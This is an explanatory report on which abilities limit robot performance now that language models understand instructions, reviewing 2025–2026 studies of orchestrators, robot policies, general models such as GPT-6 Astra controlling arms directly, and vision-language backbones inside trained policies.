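# What limits robots once AI models understand language well enough

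## How robots use language models, and what it means for one ability to be the limit

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists its main parts: actuators (the motors and grippers that produce movement), sensors, a control system that responds to the sensor readings, a structure, a power source, and computing fast enough to stop an arm when a person comes close. Most industrial robots work without any AI. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the large majority follow a script or a remote operator. A typical arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body, is an attempt to do without the script.

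Large language models now let people tell a robot what to do in ordinary words, and the software will usually work out what the words mean. Yet few robots do useful physical work outside controlled settings. Their understanding may still fall short in some way that only shows up in a real kitchen, or the limit may now be spatial reasoning, dexterity, training data, reliability or the price of the machine. To tell which, we need to know where the language model fits into a robot's system and what has to happen after the model produces its output.

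### From a request to a movement

When someone tells a robot to clear the table, many current systems first send the request to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The VLM uses the request and the camera images to produce a short command, such as "pick up the plate". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) calls this part the orchestrator. The orchestrator also judges when a step is complete and can look things up. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, it would check the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast before issuing an instruction about the rain jacket.

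The command then passes to the robot policy, the trained program that turns camera images and other readings into movements. Today the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which engineers make by training a VLM further on robot data until it outputs movements. Most of that data comes from demonstrations, in which a person does the task by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation) while the system records the camera images and the arm movements. The model learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. The designer of the test in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* puts the number of demonstrations for a task in the hundreds. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) used 449 recordings, about 13 hours in all, to train four policies to move four kinds of object from one bin to another.

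One reason to use two models is speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that keeping a legged robot upright by commanding its motors directly takes about 83 corrections a second. The general models it tested could manage one every two and a half to five seconds. The large model therefore gives only occasional commands, while the policy controls the robot continuously. The other reason is that a policy can follow only the kinds of command that appear in its robot data. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the VLM translates a complicated or unfamiliar request into one the policy can probably follow.

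The policy sends its output to a motor controller, which does not use language. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025) describes the whole chain on a humanoid, in which the policy sets a target position for each joint and a fast feedback loop converts the targets into torques, the turning forces at the motors. The last part of the chain is the robot's body. If the gripper cannot hold a wet plate, the robot will drop it however well the earlier stages work.

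The chain runs as a loop, so the system needs a rule for when control returns to the orchestrator. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study done mostly in simulation, compared three such rules: a fixed timer, a separate check on whether the step had succeeded, and a forecast by the VLM of how long the step would take. The forecast did worst, probably because a policy's mistakes are hard to predict. On tasks with several steps, it gave 43.5% success, compared with 57.4% for the success check.

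In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a real robot attempted almost exactly this request. A VLM planned how to clear a table into a container, and the robot carried out the whole plan without replanning after each step. It succeeded in five of ten trials. That success rate alone doesn't show what to fix, because the fault could lie in the plan, the push, the grasp, or the lack of replanning.

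### Binding constraints and adequate language

The binding constraint is the factor that would raise performance most if it alone improved. Comparing improvements requires a rule, because factors such as planning accuracy and motor prices are measured in different units. A simple rule is to imagine each factor becoming perfect in turn and compare how much performance would rise.

In an invented example, an orchestrator chooses the right plan for clearing the table 95% of the time, and given the right plan, the movement succeeds 40% of the time. The robot therefore clears the table in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of attempts. Perfect planning would raise that to 40%. Raising movement success to 60%, which is still poor, would raise it to 57%, and perfect movement would raise it to 95%. Movement is by far the tighter limit here, so a company that spent a year improving only the planner would gain at most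 two percentage points.

Language ability is good enough for a set of tasks when improving it further would barely raise the success rate on them. An imperfect planner can meet this standard, then stop meeting it as other abilities improve. The planner that succeeds 95% of the time is good enough while movement succeeds 40% of the time, but once movement succeeds 99% of the time, the same planner causes most of the remaining failures.

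Hu and colleagues found something like a plateau of this kind. They kept the robot policy fixed and used three sizes of Google's Gemini 2.5 as the planner, each allowed to reason before answering. From smallest to largest, success on tasks with several steps was 58%, 52% and 53%. On tasks that described the object indirectly ("Put the sourest fruit in the bowl"), it was 75%, 73% and 74%. But increasing the robot policy from one billion to three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised success on the tasks with several steps from 41% to 52%.

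Planning still mattered. When Hu and colleagues switched off the smallest planner's reasoning, its success on the hinted tasks fell from 75% to 59%. Giving the planner a written description of the scene, including which objects were touching, raised success on the tasks with several steps from 39% to 52%. The simulator supplied the contact information, which the planner had failed to get from the images. This suggests that the planner's spatial perception was weak, which can be true even when a planner understands language well. The tasks involved cups, plates and fruit on a table, and Hu and colleagues suspect that a larger planner might be more useful for something like an unfamiliar coffee machine.

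They also tried the opposite case, replacing the learned policy with a scripted one that moved almost perfectly. With the full system around the planner, success on a set of hard tasks was then about 95%. Removing parts of that system, such as the memory or the scene description, could bring success close to zero. The script obeyed only commands with words from a fixed list, which probably exaggerated the drop. Some drop is still expected from the arithmetic, because planning becomes the limit once movement is good.

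### Why the factors do not separate cleanly

Planning and movement are not independent parts, although multiplying their percentages treats them as if they were. If the orchestrator in the example also detected failed movements and allowed up to three tries, and the tries were independent, movement would succeed 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. The robot would then clear the table in about 74% of attempts instead of 38%. The whole gain would come from the orchestrator, with no change to the policy or the gripper, even though movement was supposed to be the limit.

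The rise to 78% depends heavily on the tries being independent. If the gripper cannot hold a wet plate, the robot will drop it on all three tries, and if every failure repeats like this, movement success stays at 40%. The robot also cannot retry after breaking a glass. The orchestrator has to detect failures too, and if it catches only half of them, movement success rises only to 56%. Retrying also takes time, since the robot now needs almost two tries per task on average.

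Mistaking failure for success is the more harmful error. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, a success check that was wrong one time in ten did no harm. At higher error rates, false reports of success cut performance sharply, because the planner moved on before the last step was done.

Abilities are also hard to separate in real systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested one robot policy on eight long tasks with two orchestrators. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, and the other was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had further training in spatial understanding, planning and judging progress. Replacing the general model with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 cut total failures from 44.5% to 22%. Most of the drop came from planning errors, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. Movement failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, even though the same policy controlled the robot's movements.

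Better plans give the policy more chances to fail, yet its failure rate fell from about 19% to about 10% with the better orchestrator, excluding cases that a planning error or a wrong success check had already spoiled. A likely explanation is that the better orchestrator gave instructions the policy could carry out. So a count of "movement failures" also partly measures the quality of the instructions.

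### Success at a task and paid deployment

Whether anyone will pay for a robot depends on more than its success at a task, so the main limit on its use can be different from the main limit on its success. A restaurant would not use a robot that cleared every table if the robot cost more per hour than a waiter.

Rivière and Denain judge each task on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks absent from the training data. They then give it one of five grades, from early research to production deployment. In an hour of uncut video, a humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, about four times slower than an average worker. They grade that task as validated in the lab because they know of no real deployment. They give the top grade to picking mixed items in a warehouse, where they put reliability above 99%. Raising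 reliability from 95% to 99% would cut mishandled packages from fifty in a thousand to ten, and each may require an intervention, in which a person steps in so the robot can continue.

Success rates can also hide how slowly a robot works. Arkhangelskiy measured how long each policy took to move an object on a real arm. With a 30-second cutoff, the leading policy succeeded about half the time. But the best policy's throughput was only 13.8% of that of a person teleoperating the same arm, or roughly seven times slower, and 4.2% of its runs ended in a safety stop.

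A robot's slowness matters less in a home than in a warehouse. Rivière and Denain argue that slowness is not the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and one that tidies while its owner is out could take five times as long as a person without losing its value. Transferring skills to new objects and surroundings matters more in a home, where people buy new pans and move the furniture, than in a warehouse, which can be arranged around its robots.

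### Three tests for finding the limit

The first test is to swap the AI model and keep the robot, as Hu and colleagues and the Gemini Robotics Team both did. If the success rate jumps, the old model was limiting the system, but the test can't show which of the model's abilities made the difference. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 differs from Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly in its training on spatial reasoning and task progress, so the halved failure rate is weak evidence about language. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also points out that performance in a combined system depends on the reasoning model, the policy and the interface together, so the result can't be credited to the model alone.

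If swapping one language model for another doesn't change a robot's success rate, the result is also hard to interpret. Both models may understand language well enough for the task, or the robot may move too poorly for a real difference between them to show. In the worked example, perfect planning raises the success rate from 38% to 40%, and detecting that difference would take about 9,000 trials per condition by the standard sample-size formula. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical.

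In the second test, a person steers the robot through the same interface as the AI. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on a small wheeled robot running errands related to delivering butter in a home or office. The robot had no arms, so it needed no robot policy. The models could drive, turn, take photos, read a map and send messages. Three people did the same errands with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. They completed 95% of the errands, while the best model of the time completed 40%.

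People managed with the same tools, so the tools and the robot were good enough, and it was the model that fell short. If anything, the comparison understates the models' shortfall, because the interface suited them better than it suited people, who were slower. But people use eyesight, a sense of space and manners as well as language, so the comparison alone can't show which ability the models lacked. Sharrock and colleagues had to read the models' reasoning to find that planning a route in several stages and picking up social cues gave the most trouble. The test also couldn't measure dexterity, because the robot had no arms.

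In the third test, a person teleoperates the same body, replacing both the orchestrator and the policy. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 42 simulated tasks to 30 trained policies and to three expert operators with virtual-reality controls, under the same time limits. The experts succeeded 76.03% of the time, and the best policy succeeded 8.80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, has since reached 26.92% on the benchmark by commanding the arms directly. The experts' much higher success rate means the simulated body could do far more than the software made it do.

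On the tasks that tested open-ended instructions, no policy got above 1.67%, while the experts reached about 80%. Poor movement, poor comprehension or both could explain that gap, because the operator supplies the understanding as well as the movement.

The experts' score is best read as a lower bound on what the body can do. They failed 36% of the precision trials even though each had more than 1,000 hours of practice, but the cause could be the arms, the simulator, or how little an operator can see and feel through a headset. Teleoperation also doesn't measure what the body costs or how soon it wears out, and simulated arms don't wear out.

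## How well general AI models control robots without robot training

People who say AI is now smart enough for robots usually have several abilities in mind at once, but a model can be good at language and bad at the others. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mug in the microwave. The robot needs language ability to work out which mug the speaker means and that the door must be open first. It needs spatial reasoning to turn camera images into distances and angles, such as how far the handle is from the gripper. It needs physical prediction to foresee what a movement will do, for instance that an arm coming straight down will hit the open door. It also needs closed-loop correction, which means noticing when something goes wrong, such as the mug slipping, and adjusting its next movement.

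Researchers can test how well a general model controls a robot by removing the trained policy and having the model choose every movement. This rarely worked before September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Within weeks, several groups had tested Astra on robot arms, most of them simulated.

### One movement at a time

Zhou and colleagues ran more than 2,000 trials of this kind. Astra receives camera images, readings of the arm's position and sometimes a demonstration of the task. It then issues a single command, which can move the gripper up to 20 centimetres, turn it up to 90 degrees, and open or close it by a given amount. Ordinary software rejects the command if the joints can't carry it out, and otherwise moves the arm towards the target in steps of a centimetre or less.

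Astra then gets new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target. It can review earlier images before choosing the next command. When Astra signals that the task is finished, the simulator checks, and if the task isn't finished, the loop continues. This makes the test somewhat easier than real work, because a robot washing dishes in a real kitchen would have no such check to confirm that they are done.

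The software has no ready-made skill for grasping or placing things. It also doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid the furniture, so Astra has to predict collisions.

### What depth, demonstrations and touch add

Zhou and colleagues first varied the distance information Astra received in four hard tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with household objects. With camera images alone, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials. Adding the cameras' positions and lens properties raised that to 60%. With an exact depth map, which gives the true distance at every point in the image, success was 67.5%. There were only 40 trials per condition, so even the largest of these differences might be due to chance. But about a third of the trials failed even with perfect depth information, so bad distance estimates can't be the only problem. In three example tasks, Astra's own estimates were off by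 about 2 to 4 centimetres on average, which is often accurate enough for reaching a bowl but too inaccurate for inserting a plug.

Demonstrations helped more, but only in some forms. On five hard tasks, Astra succeeded 64% of the time both with no demonstration and with still frames from a recording of the task. Written step-by-step instructions raised success to 78%, and instructions, frames and a record of the arm's movements together raised it to 86%.

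One of these tasks was to take a bowl out of a cabinet drawer. Without help, Astra went for a different bowl on top of the cabinet. With the video frames, it went for the right bowl, but the cabinet blocked its arm. It found a workable approach only when given the written steps. The frames resolved a misunderstanding but not a physical problem, which is a small example of why the two need separate names.

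The third test examined whether touch data helps. On five tasks such as plugging in a cable, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 30% when it also saw images from touch sensors in the gripper. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the forces out as numbers instead of images, success rose to 50%. Some of Astra's apparent lack of physical ability therefore comes from the input format, since it uses force data better when it can read the data as text.

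### Scores against trained policies

Zhou and colleagues then ran Astra on 164 tasks from five benchmarks. The table shows Astra's success rate on each benchmark next to that of a strong trained policy from the same comparison.

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Astra | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | One arm, household objects, altered scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms, varied scenes | 76.0% | 66.8% |
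| UniVTAC | Insertion and grasping with touch | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | Two arms, 42 tasks of many kinds | 26.92% | 19.34% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | A humanoid with fingered hands | 18.96% | 60.5% |

These scores are remarkable given that Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout, while the rival policies had trained on robot data. Zhou and colleagues call the results zero-shot, meaning without examples, but Astra's prompt for these runs included demonstrations and the camera positions. On UniVTAC, Astra also had touch readings and exact depth. It scored far below the rival policies only on the robot with fingered hands, where the model has to control many more joints and maintain several points of contact at once.

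The doubt about demonstrations does not apply to a second study, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave Astra a description of each task but no examples. Astra attempted each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks 50 times and succeeded 22.48% of the time, ahead of all 40 trained policies then on the public leaderboard but far below the expert operators' 76%. Its lead over the trained policies was narrow, and two newer policies scored above unaided Astra in a comparison later that month, which covered 30 of the tasks and gave credit for partial progress.

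The average combines very different results on two kinds of task. On tasks with open-ended instructions, Astra succeeded 31% of the time and the leading trained policy 2%. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the policy 17%. Astra picked out the symbol that completes an equation and put it in place in 40% of attempts, which no trained policy ever did. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

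Zhang and colleagues also gave the same controls to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and it succeeded 0.88% of the time. GPT-5.5 had no obvious difficulty understanding sentences like "build a tower", so better language understanding is unlikely to explain why Astra succeeded 25 times as often. More likely, Astra is better at judging positions, choosing movements and recovering from errors, though the experiment doesn't test these abilities separately.

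### Easy instructions, hard movements

Zhou and colleagues labelled their 164 tasks by what each requires. Astra succeeded 73% of the time on tasks that require understanding, such as interpreting a rule or a spatial description. It succeeded 36% of the time on tasks that require precision and 35% of the time on tasks that involve rotating, pouring or moving something on a hinge.

The overall gap of 37 percentage points between understanding and precision is somewhat inflated, because most of the understanding trials came from LIBERO-Plus, where Astra did well at nearly everything, and almost half the precision trials came from RoboCasa GR1, where it did badly at nearly everything. In each of the four benchmarks that contain both kinds of task, Astra scored 14 to 29 percentage points higher on understanding than on precision.

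Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-GeoMotion to isolate the problem. Its 36 scenes use familiar objects and simple goals, and nearly all the difficulty is in the movement. For example, the robot has to turn a long bar to fit through a narrow opening, stand a book upright in a slot, or push a plate around obstacles while keeping it flat. Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1%). In one failure, it knocked over a vase while carrying a mango towards the right place.

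With a demonstration in its prompt, Astra succeeded in half the scenes. On a task that required placing two mugs in a box with their handles turned the right way and then closing the door, it went from no successes to four out of four. The simulated arm and its controls were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the earlier failures. Astra could make the movement after seeing it but had failed to come up with it unaided, which points to physical prediction as the main weakness, more than language or the robot's body. But on a task that required putting a package into a drawer and closing it, Astra failed in all four scenes with or without a demonstration.

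The pattern was much the same on the real robot, a two-armed machine on wheels. Astra made five attempts at each of five tasks and succeeded in 10 of 25, or 40%. With one demonstration of a similar task, it succeeded in 20 of 25.

| Task on the real robot | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
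| Fit a block into a tight cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Empty a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The mango was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise, and the peach blocked the gripper's way down. Astra sometimes failed to turn the gripper across the mango's short side, and sometimes lowered it into the peach. When fitting the block into the cup, Astra sometimes grasped the block properly but then twisted the wrist to the end of its range, which left no room to finish. In both cases, a movement that looked reasonable ruled out the one that had to follow. Astra made a different kind of mistake when emptying the cup. It kept trying to reach in and grasp objects that the gripper couldn't get to, until a demonstration led it to pour them out. A person would call this a lack of common sense about objects, and no improvement to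 the gripper would have fixed it.

Some failures were dangerous. Astra knocked the shelf over in one trial. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled a two-armed robot and succeeded 20% of the time at putting a square on a peg and 0% at sorting, with or without demonstrations.

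### Where the studies of Astra agree

Other groups tested Astra with different controls and prompts. The Galbot Team's GPT-as-Policy project compared Astra alone with Astra supervising a trained policy (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026). Cheng, Yi and colleagues built GPT-Policy to test what Astra learns from videos, goal images and its own history (*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, 2026). Liu, Shen and colleagues focused on how to arrange demonstrations and memories in the prompt (*RoboICL*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues describe RoboDawn, a system in which Astra chooses from a fixed set of actions.

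The groups with detailed results agree that Astra usually works out what to do but often fails to do it. The Galbot Team found the widest spread in performance between tasks. On ten tasks that mostly involved picking up objects and putting them down, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. Given spoken-style directions for walking through simulated buildings, it reached the goal in 46 of 50 trials, more than any navigation policy in the comparison. But when Astra had to keep a cylinder turning between a robot hand's fingers, it stayed on target only 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained on that one task. Astra mostly managed to hold the object, but turning it requires letting go with some fingers and repositioning them while the others keep their grip, which Astra didn't do.

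Demonstrations improved performance in two studies but reduced it in a third. Cheng and colleagues had Astra unscrew a bottle cap on a real robot. It succeeded in none of three attempts without a demonstration, two of three with a video, and all three with a video and a record of the movements. In Liu and colleagues' tests on three real-robot tasks, average progress rose from 14 points out of 100 with no demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. But in Zhang and colleagues' simulated trials, one demonstration reduced the success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a text version reduced it to 12.9%.

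The form of the demonstration probably explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues used an example with the objects in different places, and they suspect that Astra copied positions that were wrong for the new scene. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with towels. Astra folded one perfectly after three demonstrations with it, but scored 40 out of 100 on a larger one because it followed the old motion too closely. They also found that a demonstration can leave too little room in the prompt for the model's memory of its own attempts. Astra averaged 80 points on four tasks when they split the prompt evenly between the two, but 61 when the demonstration took up nearly all the space.

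Better prompts also made Astra much more precise. Liu and colleagues keep a record in the prompt of the first moment of the attempt, several moments spread through it, and the latest one, each with the command and its result. With this record and one demonstration, Astra scored 39 out of 100 on RoboDojo's precision tasks, up from 13 in Zhang and colleagues' test and about level with the best trained policy. It got a coin fully into the slot of a piggy bank in 37 of 50 attempts, often by nudging the coin a few millimetres at a time while watching through the wrist camera. A good part of its apparent clumsiness had therefore come from how the researchers presented the task. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra studied each benchmark's training data and prepared its own notes from it, then matched or beat the best published result on most of 12 settings. The benefit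 depended on how closely that data covered the test tasks, so robot data still mattered, although it was now used in the prompt.

### Decision delay

Astra can correct its own mistakes if the scene doesn't change while it decides what to do. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it reliably picked up an object, then interfered with its camera images or movements. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned the images upside down, in six when they mirrored the images left to right, and in three when they shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. In one successful run with the controls reversed, Astra checked the view from the wrist and then wrote in its notes that it had forward and backward the wrong way round.

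General AI models control robots very slowly. In Liu and colleagues' logs, total model time divided by the number of calls comes to 29 to 47 seconds per decision, and each decision produced at most one second of movement. The same calculation for Cheng and colleagues' arm tasks on real robots gives roughly 12 to 20 seconds, including the movement. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, Astra took 28 minutes on average to do a RoboDojo task, more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies. The general models in Anthropic's earlier robotics study needed only two and a half to five seconds per decision. The set-ups differ a lot, but there is no sign here that decisions got faster as control got better.

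Slow planning only delays a robot that is moving a block on a table, but it can make a walking robot fall. When the Galbot Team had Astra plan a humanoid's whole-body motion, each call took about 40 seconds, so 30 seconds of walking required nearly three hours of computing. The simulator froze the robot mid-stride during each call, whereas a real robot would have fallen over during the first one. Even with these pauses, Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts. A specialised planner, which needs about 0.08 seconds per plan, reached it in 13 seconds.

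An obvious remedy is to call the large model less often. Liu and colleagues tried a small, fast model that decides whether the arm can keep following Astra's last plan. This cut calls by a third on one task and by almost half on another, though the success rate fell slightly on the first.

The Galbot Team had a trained policy propose movements for Astra to accept or correct. On ten RoboDojo tasks, this pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 for Astra alone, and the policy supplied 86% of the steps. But using the policy doesn't save much time if Astra has to review every proposal. In a set of kitchen tasks, the pair made more calls to the model than Astra did alone.

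### Errands and a beach ball

A year earlier, general models lacked the judgment to complete simple errands, well before movement became the difficulty. On the Butter-Bench errands, the best model scored 40% and people scored 95%. One errand required the robot to notice that a person had left the spot marked on the map and ask where they were. People always did this, but no model did in any run. Another errand required the robot to wait until someone had taken the butter, but one model announced its delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Sharrock and colleagues also saw models plan long routes as straight lines through walls. Extra training in embodied reasoning didn't help. Google's specialised model scored 27%, below the 40% of its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

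Knowing when to wait for someone is close to language ability, at least if that includes understanding what people leave unsaid. So robots did not have all the understanding they need as soon as chatbots became fluent. Astra's success in following directions through buildings suggests that route-finding has improved a great deal since then. There is less evidence on manners. In Cheng and colleagues' trials, Astra took turns properly in three games of tic-tac-toe and followed a person's pointing finger in all three attempts.

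Anthropic's Project Fetch tested how well a model can program a robot it has never used. In August 2025, two teams of employees without robotics expertise tried to get a four-legged robot to retrieve a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. On the four tasks that both teams finished, including connecting to the robot's sensors, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. When Opus 4.1 worked alone, it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

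In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) describe a repeat of the experiment less than a year later. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the same four tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, with no human help except from a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. They attribute the gain to general scaling and say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

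Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but it still couldn't control the robot well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand controller managed this after some practice, by watching each nudge and adjusting the next. Like Opus 4.7, the employees who tried to write a program for the job failed, but a more experienced colleague succeeded. Both Opus 4.7 and the novices failed because they couldn't write down in advance how to correct for a rolling ball.

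### How much general progress can still remove

An optimist about general models would point to how quickly they have improved. With the same controls, success on RoboDojo rose from 0.88% with GPT-5.5 to 22.48% with Astra. Claude went from failing to connect to a robot to working nearly 19 times as fast as assisted people. If each new general model removes a limit that robotics researchers had expected to work on for years, it might make sense to wait for the next one.

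The other reading is that the remaining difficulties have little to do with language, so further gains in language ability will do little for robots. LIBERO-GeoMotion is the best evidence for this, because its instructions are trivial and Astra still failed 32 of the 36 scenes. The results with fingered hands and with walking also support this reading.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Almost everything in the Astra studies supports the claim that language is no longer the main limit on the tasks they used. But general models can also improve at things other than language, as they evidently did between GPT-5.5 and Astra. The second reading is wrong if it is taken to mean that general training can't address limits outside language.

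The optimist's case is also uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI can see what data Astra was trained on. Cheng and colleagues give this as one reason for caution about whether its skills are new. If the training included a lot of robot data, Astra's progress came partly from robot-specific work. Anthropic's statement about Claude is clearer on this point, but Project Fetch mostly tested programming.

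The main disagreement is over whether general AI models can control robots precisely and quickly enough. Better prompts alone roughly tripled Astra's score, which is a good reason for optimism about precision. The evidence on speed is discouraging, because Astra's gains in control came with long deliberation before every movement, and a robot that takes half a minute to react can't catch a slipping plate. Models might become fast enough, but they would need to be hundreds of times faster to match the planner in the walking test.

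For now, the case for a general model is strongest where tasks vary and speed matters little, as in a home more than a factory. The Galbot Team's simulated kitchen tasks give a rough idea of how a general model compares with a trained policy. On simple tasks that the policy had been trained on, it succeeded 52% of the time and Astra alone 28%. On longer combinations that the policy had not been trained on, Astra succeeded 56% of the time and the policy 4%. Each group had only 25 attempts, but the gap on the longer combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

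## Whether a stronger language model makes a better trained robot policy

GPT-6 Astra can control an arm directly, but it takes too long over each movement for most jobs. The usual alternative is a VLA, a VLM with further training on robot data. If language ability limited these policies, a VLA built on a better VLM would perform better with the same robot data. Researchers can check this by applying the model-swap test to the VLM inside the policy.

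### Nine models in the same policy

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nine openly available VLMs. They added the same extra input token and small network to each one. The network converts the token's final internal state into the next few arm movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters, so nearly all of the policy's knowledge has to come from the VLM or the robot data. Each policy received one camera image and the instruction, and training on the robot data adjusted all of its parameters.

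Zhang and colleagues scored the policies on three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, a policy trains in three versions of a tabletop scene and then attempts chains of five instructions in a fourth. In SimplerEnv, a policy trains on recordings of a real arm and then attempts simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. LIBERO is a collection of household tasks on a tabletop, and they used its hardest group, in which each task has several steps.

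| VLM inside the policy | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
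| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Making the model larger hardly helps. The 2B version of Qwen3-VL scored highest of the nine models on Calvin and LIBERO, although the largest version has about 15 times as many parameters. Most of the differences between SimplerEnv scores could be due to chance, because each score comes from only 96 trials.

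Zhang and colleagues also compared the policies' scores with the VLMs' scores on general tests, mostly questions about images. On Calvin the correlation was strong (r = 0.84), but it came mainly from the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three, and the two groups differ in many ways. On SimplerEnv and LIBERO the correlations were slightly negative (−0.36 and −0.19), which with nine models is indistinguishable from no relationship.

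### Pretraining, vision and language

The policies still need a VLM to start from. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-VL-3B network from random weights, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its SimplerEnv score from 48% to 16%. Two other models lost about as much. These results can't show which part of the VLM's earlier training helps, because starting from random weights removes its knowledge of both images and language.

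To separate the two, they froze one part of the VLM at a time, so that training on robot data could no longer change it. One part was the vision encoder, which turns images into numbers that the rest of the network can use. The other was the word embeddings, a table that does the same for words. These are the resulting Calvin scores, out of five:

| VLM | Nothing frozen | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
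|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 3.87 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 3.49 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in vision, not language. A follow-up experiment supports the claim about vision. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B further to predict a real arm's movements from real images, then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy as before. When the extra training had updated only the language part of the model, success on SimplerEnv barely changed, from 27.6% to 28.0%. When it had also updated the vision encoder, success rose to 45.7%. The encoder had been missing something that control needs. Unfamiliarity with simulated images can't fully explain this, because the extra training used real images.

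The evidence about language is weaker because word embeddings are a small part of a language model, and the layers that combine words into meanings stayed trainable throughout. Freezing a part also shows only whether it has to change for robot work. If it doesn't, the part may already be good enough, or the benchmark may never use it.

Further training can improve a VLM for robots, depending on the training task. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about robot recordings, which improved its answers to such questions by 60% but slightly lowered its Calvin score. In *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), a 2B model trained to judge possible robot actions made a better policy than an ordinary 8B model. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points from changing only the VLM's weights, through further training aimed at robot use.

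### Much larger models

Other studies that swapped the VLM mostly found that size matters little among small models. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, put several Qwen models into a policy called ABot-M0 and ran 10,000 simulated trials of a two-armed robot with each. In the Qwen3.5 family, success was 80.6% with 0.8 billion parameters, 84.1% with 2 billion, 85.5% with 4 billion and 83.8% with 9 billion. They trained each version only once, so the drop at 9 billion may be due to chance. On real robots, *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) also found no steady gain from larger models, and only the policy built on PaliGemma-2 ever folded a shirt.

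*VLA Foundry* (2026) reports the opposite, that a stronger and larger VLM gives a stronger policy. But its two policies were close in total size, at 1.7 and 2.1 billion parameters, so the improvement probably came more from the quality of the VLM's training than from its size.

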